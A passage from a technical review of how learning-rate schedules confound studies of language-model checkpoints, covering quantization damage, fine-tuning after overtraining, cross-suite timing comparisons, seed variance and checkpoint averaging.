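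The OLMo 3 date fits this reading. A random walk levels off at the same fraction of a run, whatever its length. For OLMo 3, 2 trillion tokens is 34% of the reported 5.9 trillion training tokens, and for Pythia, 100 billion is 33% of the run. Both dates are rough, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The choice of last checkpoint would also matter in OLMo 3. Extending the plots to the end of the long-text stage and using that model as the reference would change every similarity from the first stage, including those at 2 trillion tokens. The order of morphology and semantics may well be right, but establishing it would take a semantic test that works on one checkpoint at a time, such as whether the embedding of "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "chalk".

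### A revised conclusion about quantization

Researchers have had to rethink one finding about quantization from Pythia checkpoints because of the learning-rate schedule. Quantization makes a trained model smaller by storing its weights less precisely. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so most weights have to move slightly to the nearest one, which usually raises the loss.

#### More tokens, more damage

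Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantized Pythia models of six sizes, from 160M to 12B, to 2, 3 and 4 bits. They used 20 checkpoints of each model, up to step 98,000, and measured how much quantization raised the loss on 1,000 web texts. Their fitted formula is

$$\Delta L = 0.017\,\frac{D^{0.525}}{N^{0.226}\,P^{5.50}}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and $P$ the number of bits. Doubling the tokens raises the damage by 44%. Making the model ten times larger lowers it by about 41%, and going from 4 bits to 3 makes it nearly five times as large.

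From this they predicted that quantization would work poorly on future models trained on 100 trillion tokens, especially at 2 or 3 bits. They also proposed using the damage from quantization to measure how fully trained a model is.

Ouyang and colleagues stopped at step 98,000 to avoid repeated text. But the learning rate peaked soon after the start of the steps they studied and had fallen to 31% of its peak by the end (23% if the library cut the cosine off). To explain their results, they point out that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, and suggest that quantization pushes late weights outside the small range in which they have recently moved. In Pythia, that range shrinks partly because the learning rate falls.

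#### Holding the rate constant

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested this with models trained on other schedules. They measured the damage as the relative increase in loss. They used the same main quantization method, GPTQ, which chooses rounded weights that change each layer's output on sample texts as little as possible.

Their clearest public case is SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. The damage rose early in training, then stayed roughly flat for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant. When the learning rate began to fall, after about 10 trillion tokens, the damage rose sharply to well above any earlier value. In OLMo 2, the damage grew slowly during the cosine decay and steeply during the short linear decay.

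The OLMo 2 result is weak evidence on its own, because the data changed at the same step. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained 160M models with Pythia's architecture on a single dataset. They held the learning rate constant for up to 100 billion tokens and branched off separate runs at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion, in which the rate decayed to zero. Each decay sharply increased the damage, which ended at a similar level whether a model had trained on about 10 or 100 billion tokens.

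They also repeated a 2024 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, who had likewise linked the damage to the amount of data. When each run length had its own cosine decay, the damage again grew with the number of tokens. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, it grew more slowly in a 70M model and did not grow in a 160M model.

These results don't rule out the number of tokens as a cause. The 70M model's damage still grew, and even the 160M model's rose slightly during the constant stretch. Ouyang and colleagues also found that damage began much earlier in the smaller Pythia models than in the 12B model, for which 3-bit quantization was almost harmless up to about 100 billion tokens. All the models followed the same relative schedule, so it doesn't explain that difference. They further report that the same form of law fits finished Llama and Qwen models, to which the objection about checkpoints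 taken partway through a decay applies less. But the exponent of 0.525 can no longer be read as the effect of data alone, and the prediction for 100 trillion tokens depends on that exponent.

#### Why decay makes rounding more harmful

If rounding moves each weight by a small random amount with variance $s^2$, the expected increase in loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta+\delta)\right] - L(\theta) \approx \tfrac12\, s^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H)$$

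where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the trace of the Hessian, is the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. If the trace triples, the same rounding does three times as much harm. GPTQ's errors aren't random, so this is only a guide.

In the 160M runs, the trace stayed fairly stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during each decay. The damage from quantization followed a similar pattern. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that quantization moved the weights less in models trained with low peak rates but raised the loss more, because the loss was steeper around those weights.

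Like decay, weight averaging removes scatter, but it made models more robust instead of more fragile. The researchers averaged five checkpoints, 500 steps apart, from a run at a constant learning rate. At full precision, the averaged model was better than the individual checkpoints but worse than the decayed models. After 3-bit quantization, it had a lower loss than all the decayed models. OLMo 2's averaged models were also more robust than the individual runs that were averaged.

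The learning rate at the last step doesn't determine the damage either. In one comparison, a cosine run with a much higher peak had less damage at the end than a warmup-stable-decay run, even though the cosine run's rate was lower during the final decay. The whole schedule seems to matter. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues write that the learning rate "may not directly cause this degradation". Later training stages can also change the damage. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced it, and a further stage of training on reasoning data increased it.

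Pythia's two versions could also be used to test whether a low final learning rate makes models more fragile. If it does, quantization at step 143,000 should degrade the 12B model from v0 more than the current one, and should degrade the two 2.8B models about equally.

### Are overtrained models harder to fine-tune?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) make a closely related claim in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, that too much pretraining makes a model harder to adapt afterwards. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for making models helpful and harmless, and chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint.

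The base model kept improving with more pretraining, but the fine-tuned model didn't. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion version on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, and 2% worse on ARC's science questions. It was no better than a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

These checkpoints come from one run, so each token budget "corresponded to a different final learning rate", as Springer and colleagues acknowledge. Based on Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' evidence, a lower rate alone could make the weights more fragile. The 7B OLMo models they tested showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, which suggests that a falling rate isn't enough to cause it.

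#### The control runs

To remove the difference in final rates, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Every model had its own cosine decay to zero. They then added random noise to the weights:

$$\tilde\theta = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights at the start of training, and $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise. For a fixed amount of noise, the harm grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. At first the base model improved faster than the harm grew, so more pretraining helped the noisy model. Later the harm grew faster, so more pretraining made the noisy model worse. This reversal came sooner with more noise.

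Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. With the best fine-tuning rate for each 30M model, the results depended on the task. Long pretraining eventually worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of ordinary web text for four of six tasks, including mathematics and code, and worsened performance on the fine-tuning task for two of the six. A low fine-tuning rate can sometimes avoid the harm, if it is enough to learn the new task.

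These controls address the objection that the models ended at different rates, but they don't fully address the broader objection, because a longer cosine run also trains on more tokens at low rates. In a cosine decay to zero, the rate is below 10% of its peak for about a fifth of the run, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest runs and 26 billion in the longest. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that quantization damage grew with run length under this kind of schedule, and that much or all of the growth disappeared when they held the rate constant for most of the run.

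The studies also cover different amounts of overtraining. Springer and colleagues trained their 30M model on up to 4,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 625 for the 160M model in the quantization study. Some of the fragility might appear only after very long training. SmolLM3 is evidence against this, because its quantization damage was still roughly flat after more than 3,000 tokens per parameter at a constant learning rate. But rounding weights changes them differently from fine-tuning, and a model could tolerate one better than the other.

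#### Fragility without a schedule

Springer and colleagues also have a theoretical argument that makes no use of learning-rate decay. They consider a network of two $d \times d$ matrices, $W_1W_2$, that learns to imitate a fixed matrix. Training picks up the target's features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. When the network learns a feature of strength $\sigma_n$, the loss after adding noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to every weight changes by at least

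$$\left(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n\right)\sigma_n$$

Learning the new feature lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$ but also raises it by $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$, because the network now has larger weights, which multiply the noise. With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds 1 through noise, so learning it reduces the loss overall. A feature of strength 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.09 and adds 0.15, so from that point on, further training raises the noisy network's loss.

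The network follows the gradient smoothly, with no warmup or decay, so the fragility in this model comes only from having learned more. Longer training could therefore be a cause in language models too, but we can't tell from this model how much of the decline in OLMo-1B it explains. Measuring that would require fine-tuning models of different training lengths that all went through a short decay with the same number of steps.

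### Sensitivity and the study of circuits

Quantization and fine-tuning tests measure what a model does after its weights change. They don't show whether annealing alters a probe's accuracy or which components make up a circuit. But many circuit studies also disturb the model, by removing an attention head's output or replacing it with the head's output on another text. They use the resulting rise in loss to measure the head's importance.

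If a model becomes more sensitive during the decay, the same intervention on an attention head might raise the loss more. The head would then seem to gain importance late in training even if its role hadn't changed. Tests of feature dictionaries have a similar problem. Researchers often replace a layer's activations with the dictionary's approximation of them, and an equally good approximation could look worse in a more sensitive model.

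This is an inference from results about weights. Disturbing activations may have different effects, and a refitted probe shouldn't be affected in the same way, because it doesn't change the model. A researcher can check for this by adding random noise of the same size as the intervention at each checkpoint. If removing a head raises the loss twice as much after the decay, and random noise does too, the model has probably become more sensitive overall. If only the head's effect doubles, that is much stronger evidence that its role has changed.

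The v0 12B model would show the effect of a full decay without the change of data that complicates OLMo 2.

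## Can dates from different suites and model sizes be compared?

Researchers can directly compare dates from Pythia's two 12B versions because both used the same batch size and number of training steps. Different suites rarely match in batch size, run length and peak learning rate, so which suite appears to learn something first can depend on how researchers measure progress through training.

### One event on five measures

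Suppose some property appears at step 1,500 in Pythia-6.9B and at step 1,200 in the 32B-A3B model of LLM-jp-4. These dates and the losses in the last row are invented, but the other values follow from the real schedules.

| Measure | Pythia-6.9B | LLM-jp-4 32B-A3B | Earlier in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,500 | 1,200 | LLM-jp-4 |
| Tokens | 3.1B | 5.0B | Pythia |
| Share of pretraining | 1.05% | 0.05% | LLM-jp-4 |
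| Cumulative learning rate | 0.094 | 0.144 | Pythia |
| Loss, in bits per byte | 1.4 | 1.3 | Pythia |

Which of the two checkpoints is further along depends on how training is measured. LLM-jp-4's checkpoint comes after fewer steps, but the model has seen more text because its batches are twice as large. It has still completed a smaller fraction of its run, which covers 35 times as much text. Its weights could nevertheless have moved further, because its peak learning rate is more than three times as high.

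The cumulative learning rate can support either answer, depending on how it is counted. The table gives the plain sum of the rates. If we instead count in steps at each model's own peak rate, Pythia has reached 785 and LLM-jp-4 has reached 360, which makes LLM-jp-4 earlier again. That count works well within one run, but it ignores differences in peak rate between runs.

Loss has its own problems. Models with different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so their losses per token aren't comparable. Researchers can convert them to bits per byte:

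$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\cdot\frac{N_{\text{tokens}}}{N_{\text{bytes}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss per token in nats, and the fraction on the right is the number of tokens per byte of text. Measuring loss per byte makes losses on the same text comparable, but a falling learning rate still lowers them by reducing scatter. A property that doesn't depend on scatter will therefore seem to appear at a higher loss in a constant-rate run than in one whose learning rate is already falling.

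The right measure depends on what determines when the event happens. If the model has to see a rare word enough times, tokens are the natural choice. If it needs enough updates, steps or the cumulative learning rate should work better. The share of the run completed should matter only for changes caused by a planned stage, such as learning-rate decay. Two suites aren't enough to tell which of these applies, because one of the five measures may well bring the two dates close together by chance.

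### Published dates that change places

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues' morphology dates show such a reversal in real models. The preference for correct word forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens in Pythia and between 10 and 100 billion in OLMo 3, about ten times later. As a share of training, these ranges are 0.3% to 3.3% for Pythia and 0.2% to 1.7% for OLMo 3, so OLMo 3 levelled off about twice as early. The tenfold delay disappears on this measure, though the ranges are too wide for the twofold difference to be reliable.

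The choice of measure also affects an argument in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024), which tests how well checkpoints take in new knowledge. In OLMo-1B, this ability improved until about step 118,000, or 15% of the way through training, and then declined. Pythia-1.4B showed no such decline, which the paper attributes to Pythia's run ending before the turning point.

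That is true in tokens, since Pythia trained on only about 10% as many as OLMo. But by step count, Pythia passed the turning point, because it trained for 143,000 steps. By share of training, the decline should have begun near step 21,000. The cumulative learning rate gives the same answer as tokens, because Pythia's run adds up to about 79,000 steps at the peak rate, while OLMo had probably completed more than 100,000 by its turning point. Pythia also went through its entire learning-rate decay without showing the decline, so a low learning rate alone doesn't seem to cause it.

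A third comparison is more informative about the warmup. *PolyPythias* uses the probing method that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues had applied to the MultiBERTs, on seven of their nine tasks. In the MultiBERTs, scores for parts of speech and dependency relations rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 10,000. In the Pythia models, scores on most tasks rose quickly over about the same steps, then levelled off in all but the smallest models. The table gives this period in the other measures.

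| Measure | MultiBERTs | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Tokens | 0.13B to 1.3B | 2.1B to 21B |
| Share of training | 0.05% to 0.5% | 0.7% to 7% |
| Steps at the peak rate | 50 to 5,000 | 350 to 9,300 |
| Cumulative learning rate | 0.005 to 0.5 | 0.21 to 5.6 |

Loss is left out because the MultiBERTs predict hidden words and Pythia predicts the next token, so their losses aren't directly comparable. The difference in tokens may be even larger, since Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count only 0.13 billion tokens in the first 10,000 steps of their retrained runs.

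In the MultiBERTs, the fast rise ends when the warmup ends, but in Pythia it continues for thousands of steps after the warmup ends at step 1,430. The end of warmup therefore can't be a general reason why these scores level off. The rise also doesn't end at the same cumulative learning rate in both suites. If it did, the rise in Pythia-160M would have ended near step 1,550.

However, these dates are only accurate to about the nearest power of ten. The benchmark tests in *PolyPythias* use steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, with nothing in between. If the probes used the same checkpoints, the rise could have ended anywhere between steps 3,000 and 13,000. The models also differ in training objective and data, so the matching step numbers could be a coincidence.

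### Size and peak rate in Pythia

Comparing sizes within Pythia avoids most of these problems, because all the models use the same data, batch size and warmup. But the peak learning rate falls by a factor of about 8 from the 70M model to the 12B model. If a property appears earlier in one model than in another, the cause could be size, learning rate or both.

It isn't even clear whether the difference in learning rates should make events come earlier or later in the larger model. If an event needs a fixed cumulative learning rate and occurs at step 512 in the 70M model, it would occur near step 1,480 in the 12B model. But the 12B model's hidden states are ten times as wide. The earlier comparison of readouts roughly adjusted for this by multiplying peak rate by width, which gives 0.51 for the 70M model and 0.61 for the 12B model. On that measure the larger model is slightly faster, and the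 event would occur near step 470 in the 12B model.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, the larger Pythia models generally went through the early phases of learning sooner than the smaller ones. Either their size more than made up for their lower learning rates, or the lower rates did not slow them down. But the order was reversed in Open-GPT2, the study's name for the Mistral project's GPT-2 models, where the 345M model went through these phases later than the 117M model. The study doesn't list the peak learning rates of the Open-GPT2 models, so it is hard to tell whether the rates caused the reversal.

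Dates can be compared more cleanly within two pairs of Pythia models, 410M with 1B and 6.9B with 12B. The models in each pair have the same learning-rate schedule, including the peak rate, so a difference in date between them can't come from the learning rate. It could still be due to chance, because there is only one run for each size from 1B upwards.

The probe results in *PolyPythias* suggest that differences in peak learning rate between model sizes affect timing less than the unadjusted sum of the rates implies. The 70M model's peak rate is 3.3 times the 410M model's. If both models needed the same cumulative rate and the 70M model's scores levelled off at step 10,000, the 410M model's would level off near step 32,700. But *PolyPythias* reports similar timing at all sizes. Adjusting for width lowers the prediction to about step 16,300, which would be hard to distinguish from step 10,000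 with these checkpoints.

### Agreement on order

Researchers have also asked whether models from different suites learn things in the same order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this with 91 simple tasks on ten models: three OLMo 2 models, one OLMo 3 model, four Pythia models, and Amber and Crystal from LLM360. (They are a different team from the developers of LLM-jp-4.)

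Of these tasks, 53 are basic, such as copying a string or turning "run" into "running". The other 38 are composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, the researchers took about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens, or from the whole run for Pythia. They dated each task to the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a threshold, ranked the tasks by date, and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of models.

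| Threshold | Pairs | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 36 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy | 45 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 36 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 36 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Models in every family learned copying first, followed by changes of case, word forms, translation and finally harder reasoning. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts. They learned the composite before one of its parts in 19 cases and before both in three.

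A rank correlation depends only on the order of the dates. If four tasks emerge at 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens in one model and at 60, 120, 240 and 480 billion in another, the correlation is 1, although every date differs by a factor of three. Liu and colleagues say that absolute times vary between models, so their result supports agreement only on order.

Even the agreement on order is probably weaker than the correlation of 0.81 suggests. Tasks that a model never learned all share last place in its ranking. Liu and colleagues mention that the 14 composites involving reversed words usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training. If two models failed those 14 tasks and learned the other 77 in unrelated orders, their correlation would still be about 0.39. If they failed the same third of the tasks, it would be about 0.69. Part of the agreement may therefore be about which tasks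 are too hard to learn. Repeating the calculation with only the tasks that both models learned would show how much.

This could also help explain why the correlations fall when the threshold is a share of the model's own best score, since a task stuck at low accuracy still gets a date under that threshold. Liu and colleagues give a different reason, that a weak model can reach such a threshold without being able to do the task. The learning-rate schedule is a third possible reason, because Pythia's best scores can come from the end of its learning-rate decay, whereas OLMo 2's learning rate is still at about 85% of its peak or more after a trillion tokens.

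#### Phases across architectures

*Language Model Behavioral Phases* also finds a common order, with a different method and much earlier checkpoints. The researchers used 1,418 checkpoints to measure the probability of particular words in ordinary sentences. They then fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

$$\log p_{\text{model}}(w) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{unigram}}(w) + \beta_5 \log p_{\text{5-gram}}(w) + \beta_s\, s(w)$$

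The 5-gram probability is how likely the word $w$ is after the four words before it, and $s(w)$ is how similar the meaning of $w$ is to that of the preceding text. The weight $\beta_1$ rises to a peak in the first phase. In the second, $\beta_1$ falls and $\beta_5$ rises, and in the third, both change more slowly. Every model went through these phases in the same order, but at different training steps.

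The study includes 18 new models, called Parc. Six use the same transformer design as Pythia, six use Mamba and six use RWKV. All 18 trained for 4,000 steps with about 0.5 million tokens per step. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of these models at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93.

Unlike a rank correlation, the 0.93 correlation compares models at the same date, so it could be evidence that the dates agree too. But early in training, word frequency explains most of what any of these models predicts, so two models at somewhat different stages might also correlate strongly. Comparing one model at step 640 with another at step 1,280 would test this. If that correlation were also 0.93, the original one would be little evidence that the dates agree.

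The dates clearly differ between suites. Models trained on OpenWebText, such as the Parc and Open-GPT2 models, generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, even though each of their steps covers only a quarter as much text, so token counts explain the timing no better than step counts. If the dates were measured as a share of training, Parc would almost certainly enter the phases later than Pythia, because its run is so short that a phase would have to begin at 1/36 of Pythia's step count to fall at the same share.

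### Do the schedules differ enough?

If models trained on different schedules learn things in the same order, that is evidence that the order doesn't depend much on the schedule. The more the schedules differ, the stronger this evidence is. One could object that all these runs have a short warmup and a slow decay, so their agreement is weak evidence about other schedules.

The objection is only partly right about decay. After 200 billion tokens, Pythia's learning rate has fallen to about a third of its peak, while OLMo 2's is still at about 99%. Yet the task rankings of Pythia-1.4B and the 1B OLMo 2 model have a correlation of 0.92 at the 80% threshold, so the large difference in decay has evidently not changed the order of these tasks much.

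The objection to Liu and colleagues' study holds for the warmup. They say their checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, although 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Pythia's warmup ends after 3 billion tokens, which is shorter than either spacing, so the study can't test the order in which things are learned during warmup.

The Parc models may provide a better test. The researchers matched their settings to each architecture's original training where possible, but they don't state the warmup length. If they kept Pythia's 1% of all steps, the Parc version of Pythia warmed up for only 40 steps. At the same peak rate, it would then reach Pythia's cumulative learning rate at step 512 by about step 112. That could explain why the Parc models enter the phases in fewer steps, and the shared sequence would be good evidence that the order stays the same with a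 much shorter warmup. If they instead kept Pythia's 1,430 warmup steps, neither conclusion follows. The released training code should show which warmup length they used.

Theory also suggests that the order should be fairly stable, because two abilities can change places only if they respond differently to the schedule. Suppose that ability A needs 20,000 steps at Pythia's peak rate, while ability B needs 50 billion tokens because the model must see enough examples of a rare term. A then appears after about 43 billion tokens, before B. With half the peak rate, A would appear after about 85 billion tokens, after B.

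It is plausible that abilities whose dates are close together would swap order, but not that copying and three-step arithmetic would. The shared order is therefore more reliable for broad stages than for tasks learned at about the same time. It is also not evidence that a date from one suite will hold in another.

### How much dates vary between seeds

Researchers need to know how much dates vary between runs with the same schedule before they attribute a difference in dates to the schedule. *PolyPythias* lets them measure this for small Pythia models. It adds nine runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, for ten per size. Runs of the same size differ only in their starting weights and batches.

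The broad timing hardly changed from seed to seed. Benchmark accuracy improved most after about step 1,000 in all the runs, and the probe curves had similar shapes. The paper concludes that core abilities emerge at a consistent stage across model sizes and seeds. But all fifty runs had the same warmup, so that conclusion doesn't extend to other schedules.

Individual answers varied much more. The study measures agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

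$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, $\kappa$ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. For questions with four options and 25% chance agreement, this means that two seeds gave the same answer about 78% of the time at first and 63% later. The early peak may simply reflect that the models still rely on the same word frequencies. Two runs can therefore reach an ability at the same time and still disagree on many individual questions, so a researcher should date an ability from many questions, not a few.

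To judge an effect of the schedule, the researcher needs the spread of dates, not of scores. A rough conversion is

$$s_{\text{date}} \approx \frac{s_{\text{score}}}{\text{slope of the curve}}$$

If two seeds differ by one percentage point and the score climbs ten points over 1,000 steps, they reach a given score about 100 steps apart. If the score climbs only one point over 1,000 steps, they reach it about 1,000 steps apart. Gradual changes are therefore much harder to date than sudden ones, even when the seeds have similar scores.

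With ten seeds on the original schedule and one run on a new one, the new date has to differ from the ten-seed average by about 2.4 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. On the cumulative clock, halving Pythia's warmup would move an event from step 1,000 to step 707, a shift of 29%. One run could be enough to detect this if the dates of the original seeds had a standard deviation below about 12%. An event at step 3,000 would move by only 12%, so the standard deviation would have to be below 5%. Three runs on the new schedule would raise these limits to about 20% and 8%. These figures ignore the additional error from checkpoint spacing.

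A single run can also be an outlier. *PolyPythias* identifies two of the fifty runs as having unusual final accuracy. Both are at 410M, and they are the only runs that had sudden loss spikes. If the one run on a new schedule had such a spike, its later dates would be weak evidence about the schedule.

A difference between suites isn't conclusive just because it is large relative to the differences between seeds. Chen and colleagues' BERT models differed from the MultiBERTs far more than seeds differed from each other, even though both groups used the same warmup and peak learning rate.

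## How can a study separate the schedule from the model's development?

Public suites differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely isolates the effect of the schedule. A researcher can learn more from the checkpoints of a single run. Some methods need only the published files, while others require more training, from a few thousand extra steps to a set of new runs.

### Report the learning rate

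The easiest improvement is to list the learning rate next to each checkpoint. Released optimizer states contain it, and *Latent Taxonomies* takes its rates for Pythia and OLMo 2 from those files.

One file from late in training would also show which cosine curve Pythia followed. At step 114,000, the 70M model's rate was $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ if the library scaled the curve and $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ if it cut the curve off. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a decay with "no constant tail", which would be the scaled curve, but its stated reason, that the decay lasts as long as the training run, is true of both curves.

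A single rounded learning rate for a whole suite can mislead. *Latent Taxonomies* lists about $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for Pythia and notes that the loaded rates were slightly lower. Its default starting point is the 160M model at step 50,000, where Biderman and colleagues' configuration table implies a rate of about $4.5 \times 10^{-4}$. The listed value matches the peak rate of the 410M and 1B models.

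Once the learning rate at each step is known, a researcher can replot any result against the cumulative learning rate. If a score depends only on how far the weights can move, it should rise about one-sixth as fast over the last 26,000 steps of a Pythia run as it does between steps 39,000 and 65,000. If it rises just as fast in both periods, it must depend on something else, such as the amount of text or the shrinking scatter.

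Replotting a single run is of limited help because it only stretches some parts of the axis and squeezes others. Most learning slows down over time regardless of the schedule, so a score that levels off late in training could reflect either the schedule or the model's development.

### Average neighbouring checkpoints

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints imitates a lower learning rate without any training. Take five checkpoints, $\theta_0$ to $\theta_4$, and let $u_i$ be the total change in the weights between checkpoint $i-1$ and checkpoint $i$. Their average is

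$$\tfrac15(\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3+\theta_4) = \theta_0 + \tfrac45 u_1 + \tfrac35 u_2 + \tfrac25 u_3 + \tfrac15 u_4$$

Averaging checkpoints with equal weights gives the model that would result from scaling down the same updates along a falling straight line. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, prove more generally that any falling curve corresponds to a set of weights for the average. Imitating the one-minus-square-root decay of LLM-jp-4 with five checkpoints would require giving the oldest about 45% of the weight and the newest about 11%.

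The imitation is imperfect because, at a lower learning rate, the model would have reached different weights, and its gradients and updates would have differed too. The proof treats the updates as independent of each other and leaves out the optimizer's running averages.

In *Early Weight Averaging meets High Learning Rates for LLM Pre-training*, Sanyal, Neerkaje and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of checkpoints from four Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. At regular points from step 21,000 to step 141,000, they averaged the latest five checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart. The table shows the percentage by which averaging lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on WikiText. The learning rates in the table are for the scaled cosine.

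| Step | Rate, % of peak | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 78 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| 60,000 | 67 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| 105,000 | 25 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 141,000 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The benefit of averaging shrinks as the learning rate falls, as one would expect if averaging mainly removes scatter. Sanyal and colleagues also trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model at two learning rates, one ten times the other. Averaging helped the high-rate run more and brought its loss curve close to that of a run at a lower rate. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia models benefit less because their peak rates are lower. But the peak rate can't explain the 12B model's small early gains, because the 6.9B model has the same peak rate.

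Averaging checkpoints can make the measured onset of an ability much earlier. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the averaged Pythia-1B model at step 24,000 did better than the ordinary checkpoint at step 48,000. If onset is defined as passing 50% accuracy, the averaged model had reached it by step 48,000, while the ordinary model was still at 47% at step 60,000. Averaging hardly changed scores on SciQ, a set of science questions. The onset date therefore depends heavily on scatter for LAMBADA, but much less for SciQ.

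Averaging checkpoints doesn't work for the earliest changes. In Pythia-1B, it didn't clearly help before about step 8,000. Sanyal and colleagues also mixed the weights from steps 2,000 and 20,000 in various proportions and found that the mixtures were worse than the checkpoints themselves. Two checkpoints that far apart in early training don't lie in the same low region of the loss, so their average isn't a less noisy version of either.

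Even later in training, an averaged model may not match a decayed one. Tian and colleagues compared the two in a mixture-of-experts model with 16.3 billion parameters, which had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. They continued training it on the same new data for 400 billion tokens, once with a decaying rate and once with a constant rate followed by averaging. The best averaged model scored an average of 63.95 across benchmarks, and the best decayed model scored 62.67. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a sharper difference in robustness to quantization, which averaging increased and decay reduced.

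Averaging also does not change how fast the model learned. If a property appears at the same point in training after averaging, scatter was probably not hiding it earlier, but a higher learning rate might still have made it appear sooner.

### Continue from several checkpoints at one rate

Training checkpoints further at the same learning rate is useful for comparing how well they can learn something new. *Latent Taxonomies* mixed invented facts about invented creatures into the training text, then tested whether a model extended a new property more readily to a closely related creature than to a distantly related one.

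In this comparison, the new training used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for every Pythia-160M checkpoint and $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for every checkpoint of the 1B OLMo 2 model. If the Pythia-160M checkpoints had kept their original rates, one from just after warmup would have trained at about ten times the learning rate of the final one. With a few exceptions, later checkpoints still extended the properties more selectively to close relatives, so different learning rates during the new training can't explain that trend.

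Switching to the common rate still raises the learning rate fivefold for the final Pythia-160M checkpoint and abruptly halves it for the earliest checkpoints after warmup. To save computing time, the runs also used 32 sequences per step instead of Pythia's 1,024. The smaller batch makes the random error in each gradient about 5.7 times as large, so every checkpoint also has to adjust to noisier training.

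The researchers repeated their main Pythia experiment with the original batch size. The model still learned the stated facts best, generalized less strongly to closely related facts, and generalized least to distantly related ones. It learned all of this more slowly, which they attribute to the smaller share of invented text in each batch. This check supports the main result but doesn't repeat the comparison between checkpoints.

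In the comparison of model sizes, each model kept its own original learning rate rather than a common one, and Pythia-70M's rate is more than six times that of the 2.8B model. The larger models extended properties less selectively, and their lower rates could be part of the reason. But they also memorized the facts faster, so they weren't learning everything more slowly.

Each Pythia run covered 10,000 steps, or 0.66 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text in the original pretraining. Such runs take little enough compute to repeat for many checkpoints, but they are a poor way to equalize early checkpoints before probing them. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, 10,000 steps add up to a cumulative rate of 3.0, compared with 0.77 for Pythia-160M's first 2,000 steps, so a probe applied afterwards would mostly measure the effects of the extra training.

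### Decay a branch from each checkpoint

A researcher can also start a side run from each checkpoint, lower its learning rate to zero over a fixed number of steps, and test the resulting model. The learning rate then ends at zero for every tested model, so none is partway through a decay.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) used a branch like this to get a fair baseline. They retrained OLMo-2-1B for 100,000 steps and included ten experiments in the same run, on topics such as memorization and poisoned training data. Apart from the changes for these experiments, the new model had the same starting weights and batches as the original. Its learning rate followed the original's cosine schedule for 90,000 steps, then fell linearly to zero over the last 10,000.

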